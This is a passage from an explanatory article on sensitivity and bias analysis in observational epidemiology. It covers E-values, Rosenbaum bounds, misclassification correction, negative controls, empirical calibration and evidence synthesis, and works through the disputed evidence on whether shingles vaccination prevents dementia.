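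Reporting only the E-value for the estimate can also mislead. In a study of caffeine in pregnancy, the risk ratio for low birthweight was 2.3 (1.1 to 5.2). The E-value is 4.03 for the estimate but only 1.43 for the lower limit. In a later trial, switching coffee drinkers to decaffeinated coffee did not affect birthweight.

Some investigators set a low minimum E-value for relationships that might be causal. *State Trends of Cannabis Liberalization as a Causal Driver*, a study of testicular cancer, and *Geotemporospatial and causal inferential epidemiological overview and survey of USA cannabis* both use a threshold of 1.25. That E-value corresponds to a risk ratio of just 1.04, which a trivial confounder could produce.

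Investigators can also interpret the same E-value very differently. *Association between potentially inappropriate medications and 30-day outcomes among hospitalized older adults* reports an E-value of 1.16 for the lower confidence limit of one of its two main results and concludes that the E-values support the robustness of its findings. *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and advanced liver outcomes in type 2 diabetes* also obtains about 1.16 for a confidence limit but is rightly more cautious, calling the robustness "only modest" and warning against treating an E-value as evidence of causality.

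Language models have a similar weakness. In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) gave four models 11 published associations. Three models calculated every E-value correctly, and their verdicts on whether confounding could explain the result largely followed the size of the E-value. The fourth made small errors and answered "possibly" every time. Because the E-value is calculated from the risk ratio, a verdict that follows it only restates that ratio, although Xiang and colleagues count the agreement with E-values as a success. The models' suggestions of specific unmeasured confounders were probably more useful.

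### The defenders' reply

VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that people misuse E-values. In a survey they discuss of 87 papers that reported E-values, 33 gave one only for the estimate, and only 34 named a specific confounder that might be missing. But they also point out that, of 69 comparison papers from the same journals that did not report E-values, 52 did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. Reporting an E-value imperfectly may therefore be better than not addressing unmeasured confounding.

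They have never proposed a cutoff for a large E-value, because what counts as large depends on the exposure, the outcome and what the investigators adjusted for. They recommend reporting the E-value for the confidence limit, naming the likely confounders, and comparing the E-value with the associations of variables the study measured. They would also like journals to require some sensitivity analysis in every such study, since investigators now tend to report E-values when they are large. They advise against using the data for a question if several important confounders are known to be missing.

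Zhang and Small use measured variables to gauge how much an unmeasured one could matter in a study of girls who lost a brother or sister. The bereaved girls completed 0.52 fewer years of education (0.34 to 0.70). The study did not record whether the sibling who died had been disabled, which might also have affected the surviving girl's schooling. It did record whether a girl's mother had given birth as a teenager, which was associated with 0.23 fewer years. If the sibling's disability mattered no more than that, it could not explain the whole estimate. But the interval for teenage motherhood extends to 0.38 years, slightly more than the lower limit for bereavement, so random error leaves the comparison inconclusive.

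Ioannidis and colleagues are right that an E-value adds no new evidence, but it usefully restates a risk ratio as the strength of confounding needed to explain it away. A doctor may not know whether a risk ratio of 1.5 is "robust" but may know whether frailty is three times as common among treated patients and doubles their risk of death.

Robustness to unmeasured confounding is harder to quantify when treatment changes over time, because confounding can arise at every visit. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) extends the E-value to this setting and finds that a result's vulnerability to confounding can differ substantially from what an assessment at a single time suggests. For example, if biases multiply across four visits, unmeasured confounders associated with both treatment and outcome by risk ratios of only 1.45 at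 each visit could explain an observed risk ratio of 1.5.

### Rosenbaum bounds

Matched studies often use a different method, named after the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) illustrates it with a study that matched 36,975 heavy smokers to non-smokers. In 122 pairs, exactly one of the two men died of lung cancer, and in 110 of those pairs it was the smoker. If smoking had no effect and the matching were perfect, the smoker and the non-smoker would be equally likely to be the one who died.

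If a hidden factor gives one man in a pair up to Γ (gamma) times the other's odds of being the smoker, the chance that the man who died was the smoker could be as high as Γ ÷ (1 + Γ). With Γ = 5, this chance is 83%, and the probability of seeing 110 or more pairs in which the smoker died is still only about 3%. With Γ = 6, that probability rises to about 10%. The result therefore remains statistically significant under a fivefold hidden bias but not a sixfold one. The calculation is cautious because it assumes that the hidden factor also predicts almost perfectly which man will die.

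### Correcting a misclassified outcome

E-values and Rosenbaum bounds deal only with confounding. If investigators know from outside information roughly how large another kind of error is, they can use quantitative bias analysis to recalculate the result and correct for it.

Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, use the example of a study of breastfeeding and asthma at age six that relied on parents to report asthma. They assume that parents' reports have a sensitivity of 0.83, meaning that parents report 83% of real cases, and a specificity of 0.90, meaning that they wrongly report asthma in 10% of children who don't have it.

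Suppose that parents report asthma in 173 of 1,000 breastfed children and 246 of 1,000 other children, a risk ratio of 0.70. These are invented figures. The true risk is

(reported risk + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected risk is (0.173 − 0.10) ÷ 0.73, or 10%, for breastfed children and (0.246 − 0.10) ÷ 0.73, or 20%, for the others. The corrected risk ratio is 0.50, so false reports had made the benefit look smaller.

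The corrected ratio depends heavily on specificity. It would be 0.63 if specificity were 0.95, and 0.24 if specificity were 0.85. A specificity of 0.80 is impossible here, because it would imply a negative number of breastfed children with asthma. Sensitivity cancels out of the ratio as long as it is the same in both groups.

In probabilistic bias analysis, the investigator replaces fixed values of sensitivity and specificity with ranges of plausible values. A computer draws one value of each at random, corrects the data, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the corrected results forms an interval that reflects uncertainty about the misclassification, and the investigator can also include random error.

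The interval calculated above depends on the assumption that parents in both groups made errors at the same rate. If parents of children who were not breastfed wrongly reported asthma in 18% of healthy children instead of 10%, the true risk would be about 10% in both groups and the apparent benefit would disappear.

### Several biases at once

Most studies have more than one bias, and the order in which the analyst corrects them can change the answer. Suppose families of children with asthma were also twice as likely to stay in the study. True asthma status affected who stayed, and parents then reported on the children who remained. The analyst should correct these errors in reverse order, starting with the reports. For the breastfed children, correcting the reports gives 100 cases and 900 healthy children, a risk of 10%. Giving each case a weight of one half to correct for the selection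 lowers the risk to 5.3%.

Correcting for selection first would halve the 173 reported cases, many of which are false, and give a risk of 9.5%. Correcting the reports next would then give a risk of −0.7%, which is impossible. In a less extreme example, the wrong order could give a believable but incorrect answer.

Investigators often don't know the right order in which to correct biases. Wijesuriya and colleagues therefore recommend drawing a diagram of the assumed causes and errors, and then correcting all the biases at once. In their simulations, the uncorrected estimate (on the log scale) was wrong by 51%. Correcting for only one bias (confounding, selection or errors in recorded breastfeeding) left it wrong by 47% to 56%, while correcting all the biases together reduced the error to 5%.

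In the simulations, correcting only the reports of asthma made the error more than ten times as large as making no correction. That figure may result from the simulation's settings. The listed odds ratio linking reported to actual asthma is 0.54, but the stated sensitivity and specificity imply about 44. The simulations also gave the joint method the correct size of each bias, which real investigators never have. When Wijesuriya and colleagues applied the methods to real data from Melbourne, the results differed only slightly.

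### Negative controls

Investigators can sometimes look for bias directly by using a negative control, an exposure or outcome that should show no effect but is open to the same biases as the one under study. The father's smoking had this role in the planned study of depression described earlier. Gutierrez and colleagues explain that it can also help test whether smoking in pregnancy causes obesity in the child. Both parents' smoking is related to income, diet and education, so confounding should affect the association of each with the child's obesity.

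Suppose a child's odds of obesity are 50% higher if the mother smoked during pregnancy and 45% higher if only the father did. Confounding then looks like the main explanation. If the father's smoking were not associated with obesity, an effect in the womb would be more credible.

This comparison depends on two assumptions:

- **The control has no effect of its own.** Second-hand smoke at home could affect the child, and the father's smoking would then be associated with obesity even without confounding.
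- **The same confounders affect both associations to a similar degree.** A mother's illness might influence her smoking and her child's weight but have little to do with whether the father smokes.

Smokers also tend to live with smokers. If the analyst doesn't account for the mother's smoking, the father's smoking may appear harmful only because it indicates that she smoked too.

An association with a negative control shows that the study is biased, that the control has an effect after all, or both. It does not show that the main exposure is harmless. If the odds ratio is 1.5 for maternal smoking and 1.2 for paternal smoking, there may be both confounding and a real effect of the mother's smoking. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives 1.25, but this is the effect of the mother's smoking only if confounding inflates both ratios by the same factor. Finding no association for fathers would not rule out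 confounders specific to mothers, and a small study might miss an association that exists.

Investigators can also use an outcome as the control. In 2006 Jackson and colleagues studied influenza vaccination in Americans aged 65 or over. During the influenza season, vaccinated people's risk of death was 0.56 times that of unvaccinated people. Before the season, when the vaccine could hardly have prevented any deaths, the ratio was 0.39. Healthier people were evidently more likely to get vaccinated, which could account for much of the apparent benefit during the season.

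Gutierrez and colleagues note that negative controls can also reveal recall bias, reverse causation and selection bias. A positive control, by contrast, is an exposure or outcome with a well-established effect. A method that fails to find that effect is unlikely to be reliable for a new question.

### Empirical calibration

With many negative controls, investigators can estimate how large a study's systematic errors usually are. In empirical calibration, they apply the same design and database to dozens of drugs that are not believed to cause the outcome. If random error were the only problem, about 5% of these drugs would show a statistically significant effect. Investigators estimate the bias from how much more the estimates vary than random error would explain, then widen the confidence interval for the drug they are studying to account for it.

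Suppose the negative controls have an average bias of 0.10 on the log hazard ratio scale, with a standard deviation of 0.15 after removing random error. The drug of interest has a hazard ratio of 1.30 and a standard error of 0.10, so its ordinary interval is 1.07 to 1.58. Subtracting the average bias reduces the estimate to 1.18. The new standard error is √(0.10² + 0.15²), or 0.18, and the interval becomes 0.83 to 1.67. With an unlimited number of patients, the interval would still be 0.88 to 1.58.

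In this example, 35% of drugs with no effect would appear to have a significant effect without calibration, compared with 5% after it. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) tested calibration in *Interpreting observational studies*, using three designs from published drug safety studies. They concluded that most observational studies would find a significant effect where none exists, and that calibration reduced the share of false positives to the intended 5%. Applying calibration to the published literature suggested that at least 54% of significant findings would not be significant after it.

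Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) set out the main objections in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*. The method assumes that the biases follow a normal distribution and that investigators can estimate that distribution correctly. When this assumption is badly wrong, calibration can still produce too many false positives. Calibration can also hide real effects, and missing a harmful side effect may be worse than investigating a false alarm. In the example above, calibration lowers the chance of detecting a true hazard ratio of 1.30 from 82% to 31%.

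A more basic objection is that the drug of interest may differ from the controls. Doctors may prescribe it for a disease that causes the outcome, while prescribing most of the control drugs for unrelated complaints. The spread of errors among the controls would then be a poor guide to the error in the estimate for the drug of interest. Calibration against a completed trial has the same problem, because the error measured there may not carry over to a new question. Investigators also choose control drugs partly because nobody has reported a link with the outcome, and some of those drugs may have effects that nobody has noticed.

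These objections are good reasons to report the calibrated and uncalibrated results together, but they don't justify ignoring the controls. If a third of drugs with no known effect appear harmful in a study, its ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow.

### A thousand models

Analysts can also vary their modelling choices systematically. In a specification curve, they list every reasonable option for each choice, run all the combinations, and plot the estimates from smallest to largest. Ten choices with two options each produce 1,024 models. Plotting every estimate makes it harder to publish only the one combination that happened to give a striking result.

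In *Assessment of vibration of effects due to model specification can demonstrate the instability of observational associations*, Patel, Burford and Ioannidis (2015) examined how 417 variables were related to death in an American health survey. For each variable, they ran 8,192 models, one for every combination of 13 adjustment variables. For 31% of the variables, the two ends of the range of estimates pointed in opposite directions. One was a form of vitamin E, which was associated with higher or lower mortality depending on the adjustments.

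A result this unstable deserves little confidence, but a stable one can still be wrong. As Hammerton and Munafò note, adjustment assumes that investigators measured every confounder without error. Varying the model doesn't make that assumption true. In the invented drug example, adjusting for recorded severity gave a risk ratio of 1.80 instead of 0.80. An analyst could vary ten other choices with two options each, such as how to group ages or whether to adjust for region. If none of them added information about severity, all 1,024 models would give about 1.80.

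A specification curve can also make a real effect look fragile if it includes models that estimate a different causal effect. Adjusting for blood pressure measured after treatment, for instance, would remove much of the estimated benefit of a blood pressure drug, because the drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure. Analysts should therefore include only models that estimate the same causal effect and state which important confounders none of the models could adjust for.

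## A contested case: shingles vaccination and dementia

Researchers have applied many of the methods described so far to the claim that shingles vaccination prevents dementia, but still disagree about whether it is true. The chickenpox virus, varicella zoster, stays dormant in nerve cells after childhood infection. If it reactivates later in life, it causes shingles, a painful rash. Some researchers suspect that the reactivated virus also damages the brain.

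The two main shingles vaccines have been Zostavax and Shingrix. Zostavax, which contains a weakened live virus, came into use in 2006, and its manufacturer discontinued it in 2024. Shingrix, which is still sold, contains a single protein from the virus and an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. Shingrix is better at preventing shingles, but the most important evidence on dementia concerns Zostavax.

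### Healthier people get vaccinated

In ordinary comparisons of vaccinated and unvaccinated people, the vaccinated develop dementia less often. *Association Between Herpes Zoster Vaccination and Dementia Risk*, a 2026 review, combined five estimates and found that vaccinated people had 0.72 times the risk of unvaccinated people (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.81). The five estimates varied far more than chance would explain.

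But healthier people are more likely to get vaccinated, as in the influenza study described earlier, and people whose memory is starting to fail may miss the appointment. The vaccinologist Alasdair Munro points out in *The truth about the shingles vaccine and dementia* that in several datasets, flu vaccination appears to protect against dementia almost as well as shingles vaccination does. CIDRAP's *Shingles vaccine may protect against dementia* quotes an author of a 2026 study of people entering nursing facilities, who said the vaccinated group "seemed a little bit healthier".

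Investigators can reduce this problem by comparing people who chose different vaccines. Polisky, Littmann and colleagues (2025) did this with American health records in *Varicella-zoster virus reactivation and the risk of dementia*. At least one of them works for GSK, which makes Shingrix. *VZV reactivation, immune remodeling, and dementia risk*, a review, gives their results after five years. The risk ratio for dementia, compared with pneumococcal vaccination, was 0.73 for Zostavax and 0.83 for at least two doses of Shingrix. These ratios imply about 14% more dementia among Shingrix recipients than Zostavax recipients (0.83/0.73 = 1.14), but when the investigators compared the two groups directly, Shingrix recipients had 18% less. The comparisons involved different people, so the figures need not match exactly, but the difference in direction suggests that some bias remained.

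*The recombinant shingles vaccine is associated with lower risk of dementia* (Taquet, Dercon and colleagues, 2024) used the rapid American switch from Zostavax to Shingrix as a natural experiment. Shingrix recipients had 17% more time (164 days) before a dementia diagnosis than Zostavax recipients. Both groups had chosen to get vaccinated, which removes much of the healthy-vaccinee problem, but changes over time in how often doctors diagnosed dementia could still bias the result.

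The Norwegian and Swedish public health institutes reviewed the evidence on Shingrix in Heen, Øverbø and colleagues (2026), *Efficacy and Effectiveness of the Recombinant Zoster Vaccine Against Herpes Zoster*. All four included studies of dementia found a lower risk after vaccination, but three relied on largely the same American database. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low.

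### The Welsh birthday cutoff

Wales began offering the shingles vaccine Zostavax on 1 September 2013. People born on or after 2 September 1933 were eligible for at least a year, while anyone older never became eligible. Eyting, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A natural experiment on the effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia*, found that 0.01% of people born a week too early to be eligible ever got the vaccine, compared with 47.2% of those born a week later. They followed 282,541 people without dementia for seven years, during which 35,307 were diagnosed with it. They used regression discontinuity to estimate the change in dementia risk at the birth-date cutoff.

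Eligibility lowered the risk of a dementia diagnosis by 1.3 percentage points (0.2 to 2.7). Dividing this by the jump in uptake (the Wald ratio) gives the effect of the vaccine itself:

1.3 points ÷ 0.472 = 2.8 points

Eyting and colleagues report a reduction of 3.5 points (0.6 to 7.1), or about a fifth. The figures differ because the researchers used a standard formula to choose how many birth weeks to include, which gave 134 weeks on each side of the cutoff for the effect of eligibility but 91 for the effect of vaccination. If the jump in uptake was about the same in the narrower window, the drop in diagnoses there must have been about 1.7 points. Both estimates lie well within the confidence interval, but the gap shows that a reasonable technical choice can change the result.

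The team tested the design in several ways:

- **A known effect.** Vaccination lowered the risk of shingles by 2.3 points, or 37%, similar to the reduction in randomised trials.
- **Other illnesses.** The cutoff generally had no effect on other common diseases, or on the use of other vaccines and preventive care.
- **Other dates.** People born on either side of 2 September in other years had similar rates of dementia. This matters because an early September birthday can affect when a child starts school. The team also found no jump in education at the 1933 cutoff.
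- **Earlier years.** In the seven years before the programme began, dementia was equally common on both sides of the cutoff.
- **Another method.** A difference-in-differences analysis, which subtracted any jump at 2 September in earlier birth years, gave a reduction of 3.1 points (0.4 to 5.8).

These checks make confounding an unlikely explanation, because a confounder would have to change abruptly at one date of birth and affect dementia but almost nothing else. They do much less to rule out chance, because the interval runs from a trivial benefit to one that would be extraordinary for any dementia treatment, and the second method used many of the same people.

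### Follow-up studies by the same team

In *The effect of herpes zoster vaccination on the occurrence of deaths*, Michalik, Xie and colleagues (2023) studied death certificates in England and Wales. England, which has about 95% of the combined population, used almost the same eligibility rules as Wales. Over nine years, eligibility for the vaccine prevented roughly one in 20 deaths from dementia. Death certificates depend less than medical records on how promptly a doctor diagnoses dementia.

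From November 2016, Australia offered Zostavax free to people aged 70 to 79, so those who had just turned 80 were ineligible. *Herpes Zoster Vaccination and Dementia Occurrence* (2025) used records from 65 general practices and found that eligibility reduced the probability of a new dementia diagnosis over 7.4 years by 1.8 percentage points (95% CI 0.4 to 3.3).

In *Herpes zoster vaccination and incident dementia in Canada*, Pomirchy, Chung and colleagues (2026) planned several comparisons to triangulate the effect of vaccination. They compared people in Ontario born just before and just after 1 January 1946, then repeated the comparison at another eligibility cutoff, 1 January 1945. They also compared the eligible age groups in Ontario with people of the same age in provinces that had no similar programme. This comparison would reveal a bias specific to one birth-date cutoff, but it assumes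 parallel trends in dementia diagnoses across the provinces. The main analysis covered more than 230,000 people, and Epocrates reports a reduction in dementia of about 2 percentage points over roughly five years. The other comparisons gave results in the same direction.

*The effect of shingles vaccination at different stages of the dementia* (Xie, Eyting and colleagues, 2025) used the same Welsh records to study people before and after a dementia diagnosis. Among people with no recorded cognitive impairment, vaccination reduced diagnoses of mild cognitive impairment by 3.1 percentage points over nine years (1.0 to 6.2). Among 14,350 people who already had dementia, it reduced deaths from dementia by 29.5 points (0.6 to 62.9).

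The result for deaths is hard to accept as it stands. About 49% of these patients died of dementia, so a fall of 29.5 points would mean that a single vaccination prevented more than half of such deaths. For women, the estimated fall was 52.3 points. When the team repeated the comparison for the nine years before the programme, eligibility appeared to reduce dementia deaths by 5.2 points, although nobody had yet received the vaccine. Chance could easily explain that difference (the interval ran from a 17.7-point reduction to a 6.7-point increase), but it is more than half the size of the 8.5-point effect of eligibility found after the programme began.

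### How the vaccine might work

Eyting and colleagues considered three explanations for the Welsh result. One is that preventing shingles could prevent dementia diagnoses without preventing the disease, because people with shingles see a doctor, who may notice dementia. This is implausible because vaccination appeared to prevent about three dementia diagnoses for every two people it spared from shingles. Even if every case of shingles had led to a dementia diagnosis, this explanation would account for only about two of every three diagnoses prevented. The result also held among people who saw their doctor at least once a year.

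Another possibility is that the vaccine keeps the virus dormant. Laboratory and clinical studies link reactivation to inflammation, damaged blood vessels and the build-up of amyloid and tau, the proteins that accumulate in Alzheimer's disease. The virus can also reactivate without causing a rash, so the vaccine might prevent many more reactivations than cases of shingles. In the Welsh data, people who had shingles repeatedly were more likely to develop dementia than people who had it once, and people who took antiviral drugs for shingles were less likely to. Both findings are open to the confounding that the birthday cutoff was meant to avoid. *Recombinant zoster vaccine is associated with a reduced risk of dementia* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has clearly shown how reactivation leads to dementia.

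The vaccine might instead strengthen the ageing immune system more generally. This would fit the Welsh results, in which the benefit was much larger in women than in men. For mild cognitive impairment and dementia deaths, the estimates for men were indistinguishable from zero. Men were just as likely to get the vaccine, and it protected them from shingles about as well, so they should also have benefited if dormant virus were the whole explanation. Earlier research had found that live vaccines can have broader benefits in women. Munro, however, considers an effect confined to one sex highly unlikely and thinks researchers came up with the explanations after seeing the result.

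Critics also object that the benefit appears too quickly for a disease that develops over many years. Eyting and colleagues report that the Welsh curves began to separate only after more than a year. That is still surprisingly early if the vaccine prevents the disease from starting, but less so if it slows the last stage before diagnosis.

The biological explanation is therefore plausible, but experiments support only some of its steps. It also doesn't clearly predict how Shingrix would compare with Zostavax. Shingrix should work much better if dormant virus is responsible, but might not if the benefit depends on a live vaccine.

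### A much larger study finds nothing

*Eligibility for Shingles Vaccination and Hospital-Coded Dementia in England and Wales*, a 2026 preprint by Hamilton and colleagues, used the English version of the same birthday cutoff. George Davey Smith, who helped propose the criteria for triangulation in 2017, presented the work in a lecture in June 2026. According to Munro, who describes Davey Smith as a friend, the analysis covered 6.3 million people, about 20 times as many as the Welsh study.

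In *The Shingles vaccine DOES NOT reduce dementia in England*, a strongly worded critique of the original claim, the physician Vinay Prasad reports that eligibility for the vaccine reduced recorded shingles by 0.12 percentage points over eight years but had no effect on dementia. Dementia rates did not change abruptly at the birth-date cutoff, even when the investigators used a narrower range of birth dates and ignored diagnoses in the first 12 months.

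| Place | Source of dementia data | Effect of eligibility on dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Wales | GP and hospital records, death certificates | 1.3 points fewer diagnoses |
| England and Wales | Death certificates | About 1 in 20 deaths prevented |
| Australia | GP records | 1.8 points fewer diagnoses |
| Ontario, Canada | GP records | About 2 points fewer diagnoses |
| England | Hospital records | None |

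### Three explanations for the disagreement

The English study counted only dementia that hospitals recorded, so it missed many people with the condition. But this alone should not hide a large effect. If hospitals missed half of all cases on both sides of the cutoff, the Welsh drop of 1.3 percentage points would shrink to 0.65. The Welsh estimate has a standard error of about 0.64 points, but a similar analysis of 20 times as many people would have one of about 0.14, so the smaller drop would be more than four standard errors from zero.

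Hospital records could miss the benefit if the vaccine prevented only mild cases that never reach hospital. That would be hard to reconcile with the team's own findings that vaccination prevents deaths from dementia and helps people who already have it. Munro also reports that the Welsh result changes little with hospital data alone.

Munro argues, less convincingly, that the English study must be able to detect an effect on dementia because it detected one on shingles. The drop in shingles it found was about an eighth of the 1.0-point drop in Wales, presumably because hospitals see only the more serious cases. Detecting that drop shows that the cutoff changed vaccination and that the study was large enough to find a small effect, but not how well hospitals record dementia.

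**Analytic choices.** In a regression discontinuity analysis, investigators decide how many birth weeks to include, whether to fit straight or curved lines, when follow-up starts and whom to exclude. Davey Smith argued in the lecture that this freedom can greatly change the result. But Eyting and colleagues varied most of these choices and found similar effects. According to Prasad, when the English investigators tried different choices for the Welsh analysis, the size of the effect changed but not its direction. The English null result was also stable. Analytic choices may have exaggerated the Welsh benefit, but nobody has shown that they account for all of it.

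**Chance.** Chance could explain the Welsh result if it were the only one, since the confidence interval for the effect of eligibility comes within 0.2 percentage points of zero. It is a much weaker explanation for the results from all three countries. If the vaccine did nothing, each study would have a 2.5% chance of finding a statistically significant benefit, and all three would find one about once in 64,000 attempts. That calculation assumes that the investigators fixed every analytic choice in advance and reported every country they studied. If flexible analysis raised the chance of a false benefit to 20% in each study, all three would find one about once in 125 attempts. Chance combined with flexible analysis is therefore a more plausible explanation than either alone, though the stability of the published estimates is evidence against that much flexibility.

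A real difference between the populations is less likely than any of these explanations. England and Wales used the same vaccine and the same cutoff, and it is hard to see why the vaccine would prevent a fifth of dementia diagnoses in one country and none in the other.

The discrepancy is harder to explain because most of the death certificates came from England. If eligibility prevented one in 20 dementia deaths there, hospital diagnoses should also have fallen somewhat, since many people who die of dementia spend time in hospital first. Analysing both outcomes in the same English population, with the same analytical choices, could help explain the discrepancy.

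### What the agreeing studies had in common

*Association Between Herpes Zoster Vaccination and Dementia Risk* describes the Welsh and Australian analyses as "two independent studies". They used different patients but had the same senior author, Pascal Geldsetzer of Stanford University, who was also senior author of the Canadian study and the one on death certificates. The studies that found a benefit also used the same design and vaccine, and all relied on recorded diagnoses or causes of death rather than tests of participants' memory.

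All the studies relied on the assumption that nothing else relevant changed at the cutoff. The cutoffs fell on different birthdays in three countries, so another change would have had to coincide with each one, which is improbable. The shared research team is a greater concern, because the same researchers probably had the same habits of analysis in each country. In Clinical Services Journal's *Study suggests shingles vaccine could slow dementia*, Geldsetzer said the team kept seeing a strong protective signal "in dataset after dataset". Each new dataset made chance a less likely explanation but did little to check for errors arising from those habits.

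The ordinary comparisons add little independent support, because the healthy-vaccinee problem biases them towards the same answer. The English study came from another team and was much larger, which makes it the most informative test so far. It makes a 20% reduction in dementia unlikely, though a small benefit remains possible. Munro thinks the vaccine probably doesn't prevent dementia, but Heen and colleagues consider the question unresolved.

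### What a trial could settle

Munro reports that, within days of the English result, the researcher behind the Welsh, Australian and Canadian studies published a commentary in *Nature Medicine* calling for large randomised trials of the live vaccine. The researcher argued that no other dementia intervention had ever had such robust observational evidence. Munro replies that this is a low bar, because hormone therapy, vitamin E, ginkgo and B vitamins all looked promising for dementia until they were tested in trials.

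Choosing a comparison group would be difficult. In countries that already offer Shingrix, investigators could hardly ask people to go without a vaccine that prevents a painful disease. If they gave Shingrix to the comparison group and both vaccines prevented dementia, the trial would show no difference, and readers might wrongly conclude that neither works.

Denmark's national programme doesn't include a shingles vaccine, so investigators there can compare Shingrix with no vaccination. Their trial, DAN-ZOSTER, is recruiting more than 100,000 people and will follow them for three years to see whether Shingrix prevents cardiovascular disease or dementia. Heen and colleagues also mention a trial in Finland and another planned in Norway.

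Suppose the Danish trial has 50,000 people in each group, and 3% of the unvaccinated group develop dementia in three years. A 20% reduction would mean 1,200 cases instead of 1,500, which the trial would almost certainly detect. A 5% reduction would mean 1,425 cases, which the trial would have about a 30% chance of detecting. Finding no difference would be strong evidence against a large short-term benefit from Shingrix, but not against a small benefit or one that takes longer to appear. Whatever its result, the trial would not directly show whether Zostavax, the vaccine in the Welsh study and its follow-ups, prevents dementia.

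## Combining several estimates into one conclusion

The English and Welsh studies of shingles vaccination gave different answers for almost the same birthday cutoff. Someone deciding whether to pay for a trial might want one answer that takes both into account. Researchers can combine estimates in several ways, and the right method depends on which estimates they trust and how they expect the others to be wrong.

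### Precision-weighted averages

Precision weighting, used earlier to pool genetic variants, weights each estimate by 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard error). It works well if the estimates are independent and unbiased and all measure the same effect.

García Meixide and Ríos Insua show what can happen when the effects differ. A treatment has an effect of 0 in one group of patients and 2 in another group of the same size, so the population average is 1. An unbiased study of the first group has a variance of 0.01, and an unbiased study of the second has a variance of 1. The weights are 100/101 and 1/101, or 0.9901 and 0.0099, which gives

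0.9901 × 0 + 0.0099 × 2 = 0.0198

The 95% confidence interval around this figure runs from −0.18 to 0.21, far below the population average of 1. The gap arises because the weights reflect how precisely investigators measured each group, not how many patients belong to it; neither study made a mistake. Weighting the groups equally gives the correct value of 1, with a much wider interval of 0.02 to 1.98.

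The shingles studies raise the same problem. Suppose the English study found exactly no effect of eligibility on dementia, with the standard error of 0.14 percentage points estimated earlier. The Welsh study found a reduction of 1.3 points, with a standard error of 0.64. Precision weighting would then give the Welsh result 5% of the weight and produce a pooled reduction of 0.06 points. But the two studies recorded dementia differently, so they may not have measured the same effect.

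Estimates from the same patients also need different treatment because their random errors are correlated. If two analyses each have a standard error of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, their average has a standard error of 0.97. An analyst who treated them as independent would report 0.71. The correlation also makes a small disagreement less likely to be due to chance. The difference between these two estimates has a standard error of only 0.45, so a gap of 1 would be statistically significant even though their confidence intervals overlap heavily.

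Gutierrez and colleagues suggest grouping meta-analyses by their studies' main weakness, such as reliance on measured confounders or on genetic instruments. Comparing the group averages can show which assumptions affect the result most.

### Correcting for bias before averaging

Reviewers often exclude weak studies. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* criticises this practice because any quality threshold is arbitrary and may discard valuable evidence. The alternative is to adjust each study for its rigour (how well it estimates the effect it set out to measure) and its relevance to the reviewers' question.

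*A quantitative approach to evidence triangulation* (2024) combines three types of evidence on beta-carotene and coronary heart disease. In 13 observational studies, people with a high intake had a relative risk of 0.83 (0.76 to 0.91). Five randomised trials gave 1.00 (0.98 to 1.01), and a Mendelian randomisation study gave 1.02 (0.98 to 1.07). After adjustment for bias, the combined estimate was 1.01 (0.99 to 1.02).

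This example is a weak test of the method because the trials were precise enough to dominate the combined estimate even without adjustment. A precision-weighted average of the three unadjusted results is 1.00 (0.98 to 1.01).

The adjustment matters much more when there are no trials. Suppose assessors with only the observational studies expected confounding to lower the log relative risk by 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Subtracting that bias changes the relative risk from 0.83 to 0.96. Adding the uncertainty about the bias widens the interval to between 0.71 and 1.31, and cuts the weight of these studies in any average to about a twelfth of what it was. The arithmetic is the same as in empirical calibration, but the bias figures here come from the assessors' judgement. If they had expected no bias, the apparent benefit would have remained.

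### When only one analysis may be right

When investigators believe that at least one of their analyses is valid but don't know which, averaging the estimates would mix the right answer with wrong ones. They can instead report the union of the confidence intervals, meaning every value that lies in at least one of them. If one analysis is valid, its 95% interval contains the true effect at least 95% of the time, so the union does too.

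For the shingles studies, the union runs from an increase in dementia of about 0.3 percentage points to a reduction of 2.7. The range is wide because it allows for either study being wrong. Larger studies might not narrow it much, because analyses with different biases will converge on different values however many patients they include.

Investigators can narrow the range of possible effects if they can defend a limit on the bias in each analysis. Suppose two analyses find risk reductions of 3 and 7 points, and bias can't shift the first by more than 2 points or the second by more than 3. Ignoring random error, the true reduction must lie between 1 and 5 points and also between 4 and 10, so it lies between 4 and 5. If the second analysis had found 9 points, the ranges would not overlap, and at least one of the limits would have to be wrong.

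### Biases with known directions

The direction of a bias is often easier to defend than its size. Suppose healthier people tend to take a drug, so an ordinary comparison can only overstate its benefit. A second analysis avoids that problem but counts many users as non-users, so it can only understate the benefit. If the first estimate is a reduction of 5 percentage points and the second is a reduction of 2, the true reduction is between 2 and 5.

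Random error widens this range. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.5, the investigators should subtract 1 point from the lower estimate and add 1 to the higher one, giving a range of 1 to 6. A precision-weighted average would be 3.5, with an interval of 2.8 to 4.2. That interval is narrower only because the calculation relies on the two biases cancelling. If the ordinary comparison were almost unbiased, the true reduction would be close to 5, which is outside the interval.

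This method works only if the direction of each estimate's bias is judged correctly. If healthier people were more likely to take the drug but doctors also preferred to prescribe it to frail patients, the ordinary comparison could err either way. Such a mistake is sometimes visible in the estimates. If the analysis that should overstate the benefit found 2 points and the one that should understate it found 5, the reason would have to be chance or a wrong assumption.

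### Testing whether there is any effect

Investigators may want to know only whether an effect exists. Suppose three analyses give p-values of 0.001, 0.03 and 0.20. The conclusion depends on whether one significant result is enough or all three must be significant.

If one significant result out of three is enough, the investigators have three chances of a false positive, and the overall risk could be as high as 15%. The Bonferroni correction brings it back to 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.017 here. The first result passes, so the investigators would conclude that there is an effect. But the correction deals only with chance, and a confounded analysis of a million patients may produce a p-value that passes even a much stricter threshold.

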